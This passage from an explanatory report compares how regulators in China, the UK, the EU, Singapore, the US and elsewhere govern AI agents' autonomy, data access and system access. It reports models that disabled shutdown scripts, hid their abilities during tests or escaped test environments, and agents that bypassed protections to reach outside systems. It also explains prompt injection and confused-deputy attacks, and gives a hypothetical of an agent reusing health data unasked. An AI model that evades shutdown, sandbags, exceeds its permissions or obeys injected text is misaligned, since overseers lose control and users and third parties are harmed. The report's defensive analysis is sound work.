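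The CAC therefore cannot fine a private company simply for breaching point 6. It would need another legal basis, such as China's laws on cybersecurity or personal information, although the Opinions suggest how it might interpret those laws. Wang thinks the Opinions are aimed mainly at governments, public institutions, state-owned enterprises and large platform companies. They probably have more practical force over these organisations, because a state-owned hospital or power company has strong reasons to follow a ministry's policy whether or not a court would enforce it.

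Separate rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, took effect on 15 July 2026. Some secondary pages, including Enterprise DNA's, mistakenly give that date for enforcement of the Opinions. The confusion probably arises because Chinese apps also use the word for "agent" (智能体) for chat characters that users design themselves. The *South China Morning Post* reported in July that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable human-like custom agents as those rules approached. The two documents are also easier to mix up because the Opinions warn about emotional dependence among children and older people.

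Better-informed accounts can also make the Opinions sound stricter than they are. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, describes "rules" that require developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. In the translation, that passage calls for the development of security tools and appears in a section on the industry's technical foundations.

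### Standards that could turn the policy into duties

The most likely source of binding requirements is a mandatory national standard, *Basic Requirements for the Safety of Agent Applications*. China's Standardization Law forbids firms from selling products or providing services that fail a mandatory standard, so this one would give regulators the trigger that the Opinions lack. The standards authority approved the project in July 2026, according to *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (宜, 2026). The CAC is in charge of it, and the lead drafters are the state-owned telecoms company China Mobile, a standards institute and the national computer emergency centre. Reuters reported in mid-September that the standard was still being drafted.

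The standard will cover agents that firms offer to the public, so an agent that a company builds only for its own staff would apparently fall outside it. Its drafters aim to turn broad safety limits into technical requirements that a laboratory can test. Some parts of the Opinions will be easier to convert than others. A tester can check whether an agent asks before it makes a payment, but it is much harder to check whether users have "ultimate decision-making authority", because that depends on what they understand when they click.

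China has published seven guidance standards on how agents from different firms identify themselves, find each other and work together. etnet's *【ＡＩ】智能體互聯國家標準應用推進，首批智能體身份碼完成發放* (2026) reports that the authorities issued the first identity codes, over 2,000, at a meeting in July. The codes do not limit what an agent may do alone, but they help a business dealing with an agent to trace who is responsible for it. The market regulator plans to make the identity-code standards mandatory in due course and is preparing others on audits and transactions between agents, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】智能體互聯國家標準發布，小米、快手等企業參與編制* (2026).

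In September the cybersecurity standards committee, known as TC260, published its third annual framework on AI risks. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) gives agents their own category, with four groups of risk:

- An agent may hold too many permissions, or an attacker may steal its credentials.
- It may misunderstand the goal, or someone may hijack its plan.
- The tools it calls may be malicious or return false data.
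- Its memory may leak, or may store errors that affect later tasks.

An appendix on managing these risks calls for each agent to have its own identity and as few permissions as possible, and for a person to approve high-risk operations. When an organisation retires an agent, it should withdraw the agent's credentials and shut down any remaining processes. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (2026), a South Korean opinion piece, compares the system to personnel management, with hiring, delegation, sign-off and departure.

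The framework is also voluntary, but Wen Yuheng, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, said in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. A firm that departs from it may therefore have to explain why.

On 4 November 2026, 20 organisations issued a self-discipline convention for AI agents at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. They include Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group, Douyin and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026) lists eight measures, including risk assessments, monitoring while agents run, and a cut-off for abnormal behaviour.

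The convention promises users final control over "important matters". This promise is narrower than the one in the Opinions, which give users the final say over the agent's autonomous actions in general. It is probably the only one a company could keep, since nobody can make a meaningful final decision about every file an agent opens. But companies then have to decide which matters are important, and the Opinions left much the same question open.

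### Guidance in Singapore, the United States and elsewhere

Singapore's IMDA published a voluntary framework in January 2026 under which organisations that deploy agents should limit an agent's autonomy and its range of actions separately. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Governance Frameworks Offer a Roadmap for Managing Risks* (2026) explains that before deployment an organisation should consider what the agent can do, how much autonomy it will have and whether its actions can be reversed.

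Singapore's test is easier to apply than China's three classes because it depends partly on whether an action can be reversed. A firm and its customers may disagree about whether a decision "belongs" to the user, but the firm can usually work out whether it could restore a deleted file. According to Inside Privacy's *Singapore Issues Governance and Security Guidance for Agentic AI*, the framework recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, particularly before high-stakes or irreversible actions. Under the framework, organisations should also consider how they design and present those approvals.

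The University of Hong Kong's *智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见* (2026) contrasts Singapore's "bottom-up" approach with China's "top-down" one. China's ministries choose the sectors, while Singapore leaves each organisation to assess its own agents. But the recommended controls are similar. A companion report to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists ten principles for agents, including least privilege, traceable identity, interruptibility and human oversight. These four have close counterparts in the Chinese documents.

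The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a federal agency whose standards are mostly voluntary. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure agent systems. In February its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how agents should prove their identity and obtain authorisation, and NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry standards, open protocols and security research. This work concerns security more than how decisions are divided between agent and user, though authorisation is part of both.

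The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, reportedly stated in July 2026 that it knew of no US guidance specific to agents. Whether that was accurate depends partly on what counts as guidance. The NIST documents from January and February were specific to agents, but they asked for comments and did not tell organisations what to do, so they do not contradict the claim, though they show that a federal agency was already working on the subject. The claim would be accurate only if no other federal agency had issued such guidance either, which is much harder to establish.

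South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, concentrates on ten "high-impact" fields, such as healthcare, hiring and lending. OhmyNews argues that Korea regulates where AI is used, while China regulates what AI does. It adds that Korea has no national system for managing agents' identities, permissions and retirement, although its AI Safety Institute has worked with Singapore on principles for managing agents' risks. Japan's government added material on agents to its voluntary *AI Guidelines for Business* in 2026. India's *AI Governance Guidelines* of November 2025 apply to AI in general and rely mainly on existing law.

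### One office agent under three classifications

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang define five levels of autonomy by the user's role. At level 1 the user directs the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 the user and agent collaborate, and at level 3 the agent leads but consults the user. At level 4 the user approves particular steps, and at level 5 the user only observes but can stop the agent in an emergency.

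Lawyers have proposed a third way to sort agents, based on their possible effects. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（下）* suggests four grades for agents inside a company. Grade 1 agents only read, for example to summarise documents. Grade 2 agents prepare drafts for a person to submit. Grade 3 agents use several internal systems or handle sensitive data, and grade 4 agents can have major legal, financial or safety effects.

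Suppose a company uses one agent for five tasks. The entries for China are an interpretation, because the Opinions give no examples. The other two columns also involve interpretation, but to a lesser degree.

| Action | China's class | User's role (autonomy level) | Lawyers' grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises internal documents every morning | Agent decides | Observer (5) | 1 |
| Answers customers' questions about their orders, under a permission given once | User authorises | Observer (5) | 3 |
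| Pays a supplier after a manager clicks "approve" | User authorises | Approver (4) | 4 |
| Deletes old customer files, under a permission given once | User authorises | Observer (5) | 4 |
| Collects staff data for a manager who is choosing whom to make redundant | User alone decides | Operator (1) | 3 |

The autonomy scale gives the morning summary and the deletion of customer files the same level because nobody approves either action at the time. China's classes separate them, since someone had to permit the deletion in advance. But those classes group the deletion with the supplier payment, which a manager checks every time. A company deciding where to add a safeguard would get the wrong answer from the scale in the first comparison and from the Opinions in the second.

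An agent with little autonomy can still be risky. In the redundancy example, the agent makes no decision, but it handles sensitive data about employees, and a mistake in its figures could lead to someone losing their job. The lawyers give the supplier payment their highest grade even though a manager approves it, because the grade is based on what could go wrong, and the approval is a safeguard against that.

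Singapore's question about reversibility distinguishes between answering a customer and deleting that customer's file, which China's classes and the autonomy scale do not. If the company can restore the file from a backup for 30 days, it can reasonably let the agent delete it without asking. Otherwise, a person should probably approve the deletion.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat autonomy as a design decision separate from an agent's capability and its working environment, so their scale is not meant to measure harm. The scale also suits whole agents better than single actions. The company's agent would be at level 5 for some tasks and level 1 for others, and a single label would hide most of what a regulator needs to know.

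### Can a person supervise an agent?

All these rules assume that a person can follow what the agent does and step in when necessary. That is plausible when an agent asks twice a day whether to make a payment, but much less so when it works for an hour and changes 50 files.

Some of the best field evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), a study of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. About 20% of new users' sessions ran with every action approved automatically, compared with over 40% among people who had used the product for about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

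Experienced users therefore seem to approve fewer individual steps and watch for trouble instead. This is reasonable, but it differs from what the Opinions describe, because the user learns of an action while it is happening or afterwards. The study compares people with different amounts of experience, so part of the difference may come from cautious users giving up the product early. The users are also mostly programmers, who can usually reverse a bad change to their code, while an accounts clerk can't always reverse a payment.

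Anthropic also sampled the actions of other companies' agents that run on its models. Claude classified about 73% of these actions as having some human involvement and 0.8% as irreversible. The low share of irreversible actions is reassuring, since people could concentrate on a small number of dangerous actions. The 73% figure is weaker evidence, because a model can't tell from the request alone whether the person involved was paying attention.

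In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. This could mean that most requests are sensible, or that users approve them without reading. The percentage alone is not enough to tell which. That would require a count of the harmful requests that users approved and refused. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has an interest in presenting fewer approval requests as an improvement.

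Attention is likely to fade when harmful requests are rare. If an office worker answers 40 requests a day and one in a thousand is harmful, the worker will meet a harmful request about once every five weeks, after approving roughly a thousand harmless ones. Requests that are nearly always safe encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too readily.

One response is to let software learn what each user would allow. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues studied how people decide which data an agent may use, and trained a model to predict their decisions. The model was right about 85% of the time, and its high-confidence predictions were right more often. At 85%, it would get about six of the office worker's 40 daily decisions wrong, though some of those errors would only refuse something harmless. It is also doubtful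 whether a predicted decision would count as the user's authorisation under China's Opinions.

Regulators and lawyers have mostly responded by asking for fewer and better approvals. IMDA recommends requiring approval only at significant checkpoints, training approvers and regularly auditing how well their oversight works. The lawyers writing for Mondaq suggest spot checks afterwards for low-risk tasks, confirmation at key steps for medium-risk ones, and prior approval, a second reviewer or a human doing the job for high-risk or irreversible actions. The EU's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to help human overseers stay aware of automation bias. The UK's regulators add that a firm stays responsible however autonomous its agent is, which establishes who is liable for a mistake but does not make it easier to catch.

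Another approach relies less on a supervisor's attention. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts think fears of runaway agents are exaggerated, because people can cap an agent's computing power and spending, restrict its access and shut it down. Unlike approvals, such limits work while the supervisor is asleep.

A spending cap or an off switch loses its advantage if the agent can get around it. TC260's framework, published four months after the Opinions, cites industry reports of models that altered or disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, hid their abilities during tests, or broke out of isolated test environments. These reports concern a few models, and a failure in a test does not show how often an ordinary office agent would do the same. But they suggest that a company should put the spending cap and the off switch in systems the agent has no permission to change.

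Actions within those limits would still need approval, and companies can check whether the approvals work. The Mondaq lawyers recommend tracking how often people reject an agent's requests. A company could also occasionally insert a request that staff should refuse, such as a payment to an unknown account, and count how many people approve it.

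## Access to personal data

A user can protect herself by approving every step an agent takes, but her approval does little for the other people whose data it handles. Data protection law covers them too. The main statute in the EU is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the UK has its own version, the UK GDPR. Both define personal data as any information about an identifiable person, and they apply to almost anything an organisation does with it, from reading it to deleting it. Neither has a computing-power threshold or a separate category for agents, so both can apply as soon as a product opens its first email.

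Suppose a landlord with six flats uses an AI agent to manage her inbox and calendar. The agent answers routine messages, books repairs and arranges viewings. She uses the same account for her business and her private life.

### What the agent reads

A landlord's AI agent with access to her messages and calendar can read a tenant's report of a broken boiler, another tenant's explanation that he paid late because he was in hospital, payslips from people who hope to rent a flat, a plumber's quote, a message from her sister about the sister's divorce, and the names of everyone she plans to meet. The landlord accepted the supplier's terms when she signed up, but nobody asked the people who wrote to her whether a software company could process their messages.

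In *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its January 2026 report on agents, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) warned that such assistants could accumulate extensive information about their users and the people those users deal with, which raises the risk of surveillance and data breaches. Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, wrote in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) that an agent with access to emails or meeting minutes can expose data about people who have nothing to do with its task.

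The agent also produces new data. It may store a note that the tenant in flat 3 "pays late", or infer from the hospital message that he has a chronic illness. The law sets stricter conditions for "special categories" of data, which include health, religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation. The ICO warns that an agent may infer and use such data even when its purpose doesn't require it. A wrong inference kept in the agent's memory can affect every later decision about that tenant.

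An organisation that obtains someone's personal data from another source must normally tell them within a reasonable period. The ICO calls it "invisible processing" when people don't know that anyone is using their data. The landlord's sister is probably in this position.

### Who is legally responsible

Data protection law places most duties on the "controller", the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A "processor" handles data on a controller's behalf and has fewer duties. An AI agent is neither, since the law treats it as a tool.

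The AEPD suggests working out the roles by imagining that a person does the agent's job. If an office assistant or an outside travel agency booked an employee's trip, the employer would remain the controller and the agency would be its processor. The same analysis applies if software replaces either of them. The landlord is therefore the controller for the data she uses to run her flats, and the agent's supplier is her processor as long as it acts only on her behalf. If the supplier also uses her tenants' emails for its own purposes, such as training a model, it becomes a controller for that use.

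Her private messages are harder to classify. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, so the landlord has no obligations to her sister under it when she reads about the divorce. The exemption does not cover a company that provides the means of processing the messages. The AEPD left domestic use out of its guidance but noted that it may also have legal implications.

Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO has seen developers describe themselves as controllers only for initial development, maintenance and security, leaving other firms responsible for whatever happens later. The ICO replied that organisations should interpret the term "controller" broadly, and that a firm may be a controller because it decides on protocols, permissions and access controls.

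In this example, the supplier chose to request the whole mailbox rather than one folder and set how long the agent's memory lasts, and the landlord clicked "allow". The ICO's broad reading matters most to the sister, who might otherwise have no controller to complain about. It also fits the ICO's view that members of the public are unlikely to have the skills to govern an agent alone. The drawback is that several firms may be controllers for different parts of one task, so a tenant who wants a mistake corrected may not know which one to ask.

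### Purpose and legal basis

A controller needs a specific purpose for using personal data and one of six legal bases, three of which are relevant here. Consent requires a free and informed choice. The contract basis covers processing that is necessary for a contract with the person, or for steps they requested before signing one. Legitimate interests require the controller to identify an interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and check that the rights of the people affected do not outweigh it.

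According to Legal 500, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) considers that neither a user's instruction nor the supplier's terms of service can justify everything an agent does. Contract, as a legal basis for processing personal data, covers only what is objectively necessary for the service the user requested, and different stages of a task may need different legal bases. If the agent reads or stores information on the user's phone, the UK's rules on electronic communications may also require the user's consent.

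The table applies these rules to the example. Its entries are an interpretation, and a court might divide the roles differently.

| Data | Person concerned | Probable controller | Possible legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The landlord's own meetings | Landlord | Supplier | Contract with her |
| Report of a broken boiler | Tenant | Landlord | Tenancy contract |
| Message about a hospital stay | Tenant | Landlord | Legitimate interests, plus a separate condition for health data |
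| Payslips | Applicant | Landlord | Steps the applicant requested before a contract |
| Message about a divorce | Sister | Supplier, if anyone | Legitimate interests, if the balance allows |

Processing the hospital message is the hardest to justify. Explicit consent is the most familiar condition for using health data, but the tenant was explaining a late payment and did not give consent. The ICO suggests that organisations consider technical measures that restrict an agent's ability to infer and use such data. The supplier could, for example, have the agent leave messages about illness for the landlord to read herself. But the agent would have to process a message to recognise that it concerns illness, so this would only reduce the problem.

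### When the agent passes data on

To get a boiler repaired, an agent gives a repair platform the tenant's name, address, phone number and the hours he is at home. The AEPD points out that such calls to outside services send data out in the middle of a task, possibly without the user or the controller noticing.

The landlord must know whether the platform handles the data only on her behalf or also for its own purposes, and must tell her tenants which organisations receive their data. If the platform is in another country, the rules on international transfers may apply. The platform may also ask the agent to accept cookies or agree to further uses of the data. The AEPD advises controllers not to let agents give such consent automatically without some form of control.

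Careful design can limit the personal data an agent collects and shares. The AEPD gives the example of an agent checking whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. It could download the whole list or ask the organiser about that one name. Likewise, the repair platform needs an address and a time, but not the email in which the tenant mentions his hospital stay.

An outsider can also trick the agent into sending data out. Someone could send the landlord an enquiry about a flat with a hidden line that tells the agent to forward the latest payslips to another address. The agent might do so, because language models do not reliably distinguish text they should read from instructions they should follow. This kind of attack is called prompt injection.

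The AEPD recommends a "Rule of 2", which comes from browser security and has been adapted for AI agents by Meta and others. Without safeguards, an agent may do no more than two of the following: process unchecked content from outside, access sensitive data, and act without supervision. The AEPD gives the example of an agent that replies to email automatically, and concludes that a version that does all three should not be allowed.

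The landlord could approve each outgoing message herself and let the agent read everything. She could let it act alone on her files if it uses only information whose integrity she can guarantee. Or she could let it answer strangers on its own but deny it access to the payslips. Each option makes the agent somewhat less convenient for her. The AEPD treats the rule as a minimum for security, and an agent that follows it may still collect more data than it needs.

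### Limits on data and purpose

Under the principle of data minimisation, organisations may use only the data they need for their purpose. A landlord's AI agent needs one email thread and Thursday's calendar to arrange a viewing that day. But if she asks what she promised the tenant in flat 3 when he moved in, the agent may have to search years of messages, and nobody can tell beforehand which of them matter.

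The people the ICO consulted disagreed about how to control agents' access to personal data. Many wanted users to choose in advance what an agent may open for each purpose, and some suggested widening its access gradually as it proved reliable. Others preferred broad access from the start, because agents perform better with more context. The ICO thinks organisations should not give an agent access to data merely because it might be useful later. It compares this approach to least privilege, the security principle of granting only the permissions a task requires.

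A supplier could keep the mailbox behind a search tool that gives the model only the messages matching a request. The model would read far less, although a faulty search or a successful attack could still expose the rest. William Malcolm, the ICO's executive director for regulatory risk and innovation, acknowledged in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (2026) that permissions that change as an agent works create a security risk of their own. He advises users to start with limited access and to check whether a permission covers one task or continues indefinitely.

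Agents can also reduce how much personal data people see. The AEPD suggests letting an agent use sensitive data that a task requires without showing it to staff. The landlord's agent could compare an applicant's payslip with the rent and tell her only whether the income is high enough. Data minimisation conflicts less with usefulness when an agent has a narrow job than when it manages a whole inbox.

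Purpose limitation causes a similar difficulty. Organisations must decide why they are using data and tell the people concerned, but the landlord's instruction to "keep the flats occupied" leaves the agent to work out the steps. Suppose a tenant writes that she is pregnant and has to postpone an inspection. The agent concludes that she will soon need a larger home and starts drafting an advertisement for her flat. Without being asked to, it has reused health information that she gave to explain the postponement.

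According to Legal 500, the ICO considers that an agent's ability to find a new use for personal data does not make that use compatible with the original purpose. The ICO also warns organisations against defining purposes so broadly that they cover anything an agent might do, and recommends a specific purpose for each stage of processing. This works well for tasks with predictable stages, such as a repair, but less well when the goal lets the agent devise its own stages.

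Suppliers can't easily avoid the limit by describing product development as research. The ICO thinks that processing purely for internal, commercial product development is unlikely to qualify for the rules that let scientists reuse data. Legal 500 contrasts this with ICO guidance from February 2026, under which a company that trains an algorithm only to improve its future decisions can sometimes qualify. Until the ICO reconciles the two, a supplier that wants to use tenants' emails to improve its agent can't be sure whether the research rules apply.

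### Human review at speed

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right, with limited exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed some of these restrictions in the UK, as Howes Percival's *ICO sounds note of caution on agentic AI* explains. UK organisations must still inform people about significant automated decisions, let them contest the result and provide human intervention on request.

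These rules could apply to the landlord's agent even if nobody designed it to make decisions. Suppose 60 people ask to view a flat. The agent reads their messages, ranks them by income and apparent reliability, offers ten of them a viewing and refuses the rest. The AEPD regards a decision as significant if it could considerably affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a lasting effect, or exclude or discriminate against people. Missing one viewing might not meet that test, but being shut out of scarce housing could.

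If the landlord looked at the shortlist and clicked "approve", that might not count as human involvement. Legal 500 reports that the ICO expects organisations to assess the whole workflow, because human input at one point in a chain of machine decisions is not necessarily meaningful. The reviewer should be able to change the outcome, understand the system's logic and limitations, and weigh the factors it relied on. If the landlord spent five minutes on each of the 60 applications, she would need five hours and would do most of the work she wanted the agent to do.

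Reviewing decisions afterwards is quicker for the landlord but less useful to the applicant. By the time a rejected applicant complains and the landlord finds that the agent misread a payslip, someone else may have signed the lease. The ICO gives a similar example, in which a lettings company's system judges a potential tenant on incorrect information. If the system has drawn on many sources and added its own inferences, the company may struggle to find the original error. Logs help reconstruct what happened, but they do not get the applicant the flat. The landlord could have the agent hold refusals for a day so that applicants can correct their details. That would slow the agent down, but probably by less than reviewing every application in full.

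### The ICO's work on agents

The ICO had identified agents as an emerging risk by June 2025, when it published a strategy on AI and biometrics. Society for Computers & Law's *ICO issues AI and biometrics strategy* (2025) reports that the regulator was concerned about accountability and redress when systems act autonomously. On 8 January 2026 the ICO published its first detailed report on agentic AI, which offers what it called "early thoughts" and explores four possible futures over the next two to five years. The ICO found that an agent's design, including the data and tools available to it, affects how the law applies. The report is explicitly not guidance or a statement of formal regulatory expectations, according to Inside Privacy, but firms must still comply with the law it discusses.

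On 31 March 2026 the ICO began consulting on draft guidance about automated decisions, following the changes to UK law. Reed Smith (2026) notes that the draft is relevant to many systems that rank, approve or refuse people, though it is not specific to agents. The DRCF, to which the ICO belongs, published its joint paper on agents on the day the consultation opened.

On 8 October 2026, the ICO announced that ten developers of large AI models had changed their data protection practices or committed to do so, that it had made enquiries about recent incidents involving agents, and that it was opening a call for evidence on agents.

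The commitments came from Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. According to the ICO, they include clearer information, better ways for people to exercise their rights and more rigorous assessment of safeguards. An eleventh company, xAI, was also part of the programme, but the ICO paused its engagement with xAI when it opened a formal investigation into the company's Grok system.

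These promises mainly concern how the companies train their models. TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026) lists the weaknesses the ICO found, including vague descriptions of training data and a lack of evidence that using personal data was necessary. The changes may help someone whose old blog posts ended up in a training set, but they don't settle whether the landlord's AI agent may read her sister's email.

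Biometric Update's *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit* is sceptical of the exercise and suggests that the central question may be what happens when a very large company ignores the law. The ICO says it is monitoring progress, but it accepts that current training practices make it technically difficult to comply with UK law, and has raised this with the government.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) sent enquiries to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It asked what risk assessments and safeguards were in place when agents reportedly bypassed protections and accessed outside systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. The ICO cited potential concerns about safeguards, accountability and oversight. It did not say whether it had used its legal power to demand this information or had only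 requested it.

The ICO has not announced that any of the four organisations broke data protection law. It described its enquiries as ongoing in October, and Malcolm reported no result when he wrote about agents on 24 November.

The call for evidence ran for six weeks and contained 45 questions on six subjects: security, transparency, accountability, automated decisions, fairness and purpose limitation, and legal basis (National Law Review's *UK regulator launches call for evidence on agentic AI* (2026)). The ICO also used it to set out some of its current expectations. It wants organisations to decide deliberately how much autonomy to design into an agent, and suggests registering every agent with an owner, a set purpose and set permissions. It doubts that a general explanation at the start of a task is always enough, but accepts that further notices during the task may make a product less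 convenient.

The call closed on 20 November. Malcolm announced that guidance would follow in spring 2027. That will be almost two years after the ICO first named agents as an emerging risk. The evidence will also inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Suppliers are already launching products, and Malcolm warned that the ICO would act against organisations that rush to market without considering privacy or giving users meaningful control.

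### Other authorities and China's industry pact

The AEPD went into practical detail earlier than the ICO. Its 71-page guidance of February 2026, for organisations that use agents to process personal data, covers contracts, memory, logs and human supervision. It does not treat every agent as high-risk, and whether a formal impact assessment is needed depends on what the agent does. The landlord could therefore need one for screening applicants but not for booking repairs.

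The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, has addressed agents less formally, in a podcast that discussed how an agent's errors can pass through several decisions before anyone notices, according to Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications*. In the week of 24 November 2026, the Global Privacy Assembly, an international forum of data protection authorities, adopted a resolution on privacy-protective agents that the ICO co-sponsored. The resolution expresses a shared position, but each authority still has to enforce its own national law.

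In July 2026 the China Internet Association, an industry body, released a pact on how agents should collect, process and use personal data. Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, Volcengine and 27 other internet companies were among the first signatories, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026).

The pact is self-regulatory, like the convention on agents that other Chinese organisations issued in November. By contrast, the ICO, which can fine companies, obtained its commitments after supervising the companies and is checking their progress. Chinese firms must comply with the country's Personal Information Protection Law whether or not they signed the pact. A signatory that broke the pact would risk a government fine only if it had also broken that law or another one.

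## Access to computers, accounts and online platforms

Data protection law covers what an agent learns about people, but an agent can also do harm without learning anything about them. If the landlord's agent has her passwords, it can change the bank details on her invoices, delete her files, send messages in her name and order goods on her accounts. The systems it uses can rarely distinguish its actions from hers.

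The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, gives an example that involves no personal data. A company lets an agent write to any file on its devices so that the agent can install software updates. A malicious employee outside the IT department asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. Security engineers call such an agent a "confused deputy" because someone with few permissions gets it to use its own on their behalf.

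A stranger can also give the instruction. The prompt injection attack on the landlord's payslips would work equally well through a web page with hidden instructions to change a password or approve a payment. The agencies regard filtering what the agent reads as only a partial remedy. Limiting the agent's permissions is more dependable, since an agent with no means of paying can't pay anyone, even if an attacker misleads it.

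Misuse of a trusted agent is also hard to spot afterwards. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent, then uses the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the agent was authorized to do both.

### Official limits on OpenClaw

Chinese authorities acted on these concerns in early 2026, when OpenClaw spread quickly among companies and consumers. OpenClaw is an open-source agent by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger that people install on their own computers and connect to tools, data and AI models. Because anyone can download it, a regulator can't easily control it through a supplier, so the authorities addressed its users.

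The public warnings came from technical bodies. *China’s OpenClaw AI Boom Turns Into a Security Crackdown*, by NTD, a broadcaster strongly opposed to the Chinese government, dates the earliest to 5 February, when an industrial cyber security team warned about badly configured installations. CNCERT, the national computer emergency centre, followed in March. Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team issued advisory on OpenClaw* (2026) reports its warning that the software runs with high-level system privileges and has weak default settings, which might let an attacker take full control of a machine. It dates the advisory to 12 March, while Trivium China's *Beijing throws cold water on the OpenClaw frenzy* (2026) dates CNCERT's warning to 10 March.

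On 11 March the industry ministry's vulnerability database published "six dos and six don'ts" for using OpenClaw more safely in offices, IT operations, personal assistance and financial trading. Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) reports that they include installing official updates, strictly limiting the software's exposure to the internet and granting it as few privileges as possible. The advice did not forbid anyone to use OpenClaw.

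State employers went further, though only unnamed sources have described their instructions. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reported on 11 March that government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, had received notices warning them against installing the software on office devices. Several had to report existing installations for security checks and possible removal. Reuters, in a report reposted by MEXC, cited two people. One said regulators had told staff at state-owned enterprises to avoid OpenClaw altogether, in some cases even on personal phones and computers. The other, from a government agency, said there was no outright ban there, but staff had been told not to install it.

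The Tom's Hardware headline *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* is too strong. The reports describe instructions that varied between workplaces and did not apply to private companies or the public. The state needed no new legal power to issue them, because it was acting as an employer and as the owner of the machines.

Security is a stated reason for the public advisories and a reported reason for the notices. OpenClaw may also have prompted the Opinions on agents that China published two months later. This is an inference, but it has some support because the CAC, which led work on the Opinions and complained of agents' "elevated permissions", also oversees CNCERT.

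Outside China, Thailand's computer emergency response team, ThaiCERT, recommended in its *Warning for OpenClaw Users* that users run the software in an isolated environment, keep its management ports off the public internet and add only extensions from trusted sources. Singapore also issued guidance in May 2026.

### What the cyber security agencies advise

The joint guidance covers more than any one product. The Australian agency wrote it with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April, and CISA (2026) the next day. It gives non-binding advice to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry.

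The agencies recommend never giving an agent "broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems", and using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest that organisations ask whether they need an agent at all, since dropping a pointless process may be safer than automating it.

Like the Singaporean and Chinese frameworks, the guidance calls for traceable agents with few permissions and people who can step in. It adds some technical detail:

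- Each agent should have its own cryptographic keys, and systems should refuse any agent that is missing from a trusted registry.
- Systems should check permissions each time an agent acts, because an attacker can exploit an approval that the system checked only once, at start-up.
- An agent should not be able to raise its own privileges or write to the logs that record what it does.

The agencies' examples of excessive access include a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. By this standard, the landlord's agent might reasonably have access to her mailbox, but an office assistant should not have access to every mailbox in the company.

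The limit to low-risk tasks is harder to reconcile with the agencies' other advice, which includes deploying agents in phases and increasing their access and autonomy as operators gain experience. An agent permanently limited to low-risk work would have little use for the later phases. The limit most likely reflects how far the agencies trust agents now, since they say that the relevant security tools and standards are still immature.

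### The US executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing existing criminal laws on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud against people who use AI to break into computers. This includes "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data or information" that someone then uses for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

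Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security* notes that the order creates no new offences and that its provisions on frontier models cannot be used to require a licence for releasing AI models. Federal prosecutors can therefore pursue a person who misuses an agent, but nobody needs official approval to put one on the market.

The order also leaves open when an agent's access is unlawful. That depends largely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the 1986 federal anti-hacking law, which forbids access to a computer "without authorization". An agent that breaks into an account by guessing the password is clearly covered, but it is much less clear whether the law applies when a customer gives an agent her own password and the website objects.

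### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon has been fighting Perplexity, the company behind the Comet browser, since November 2025 over whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes the resulting decision as the first by a federal appeals court on that question.

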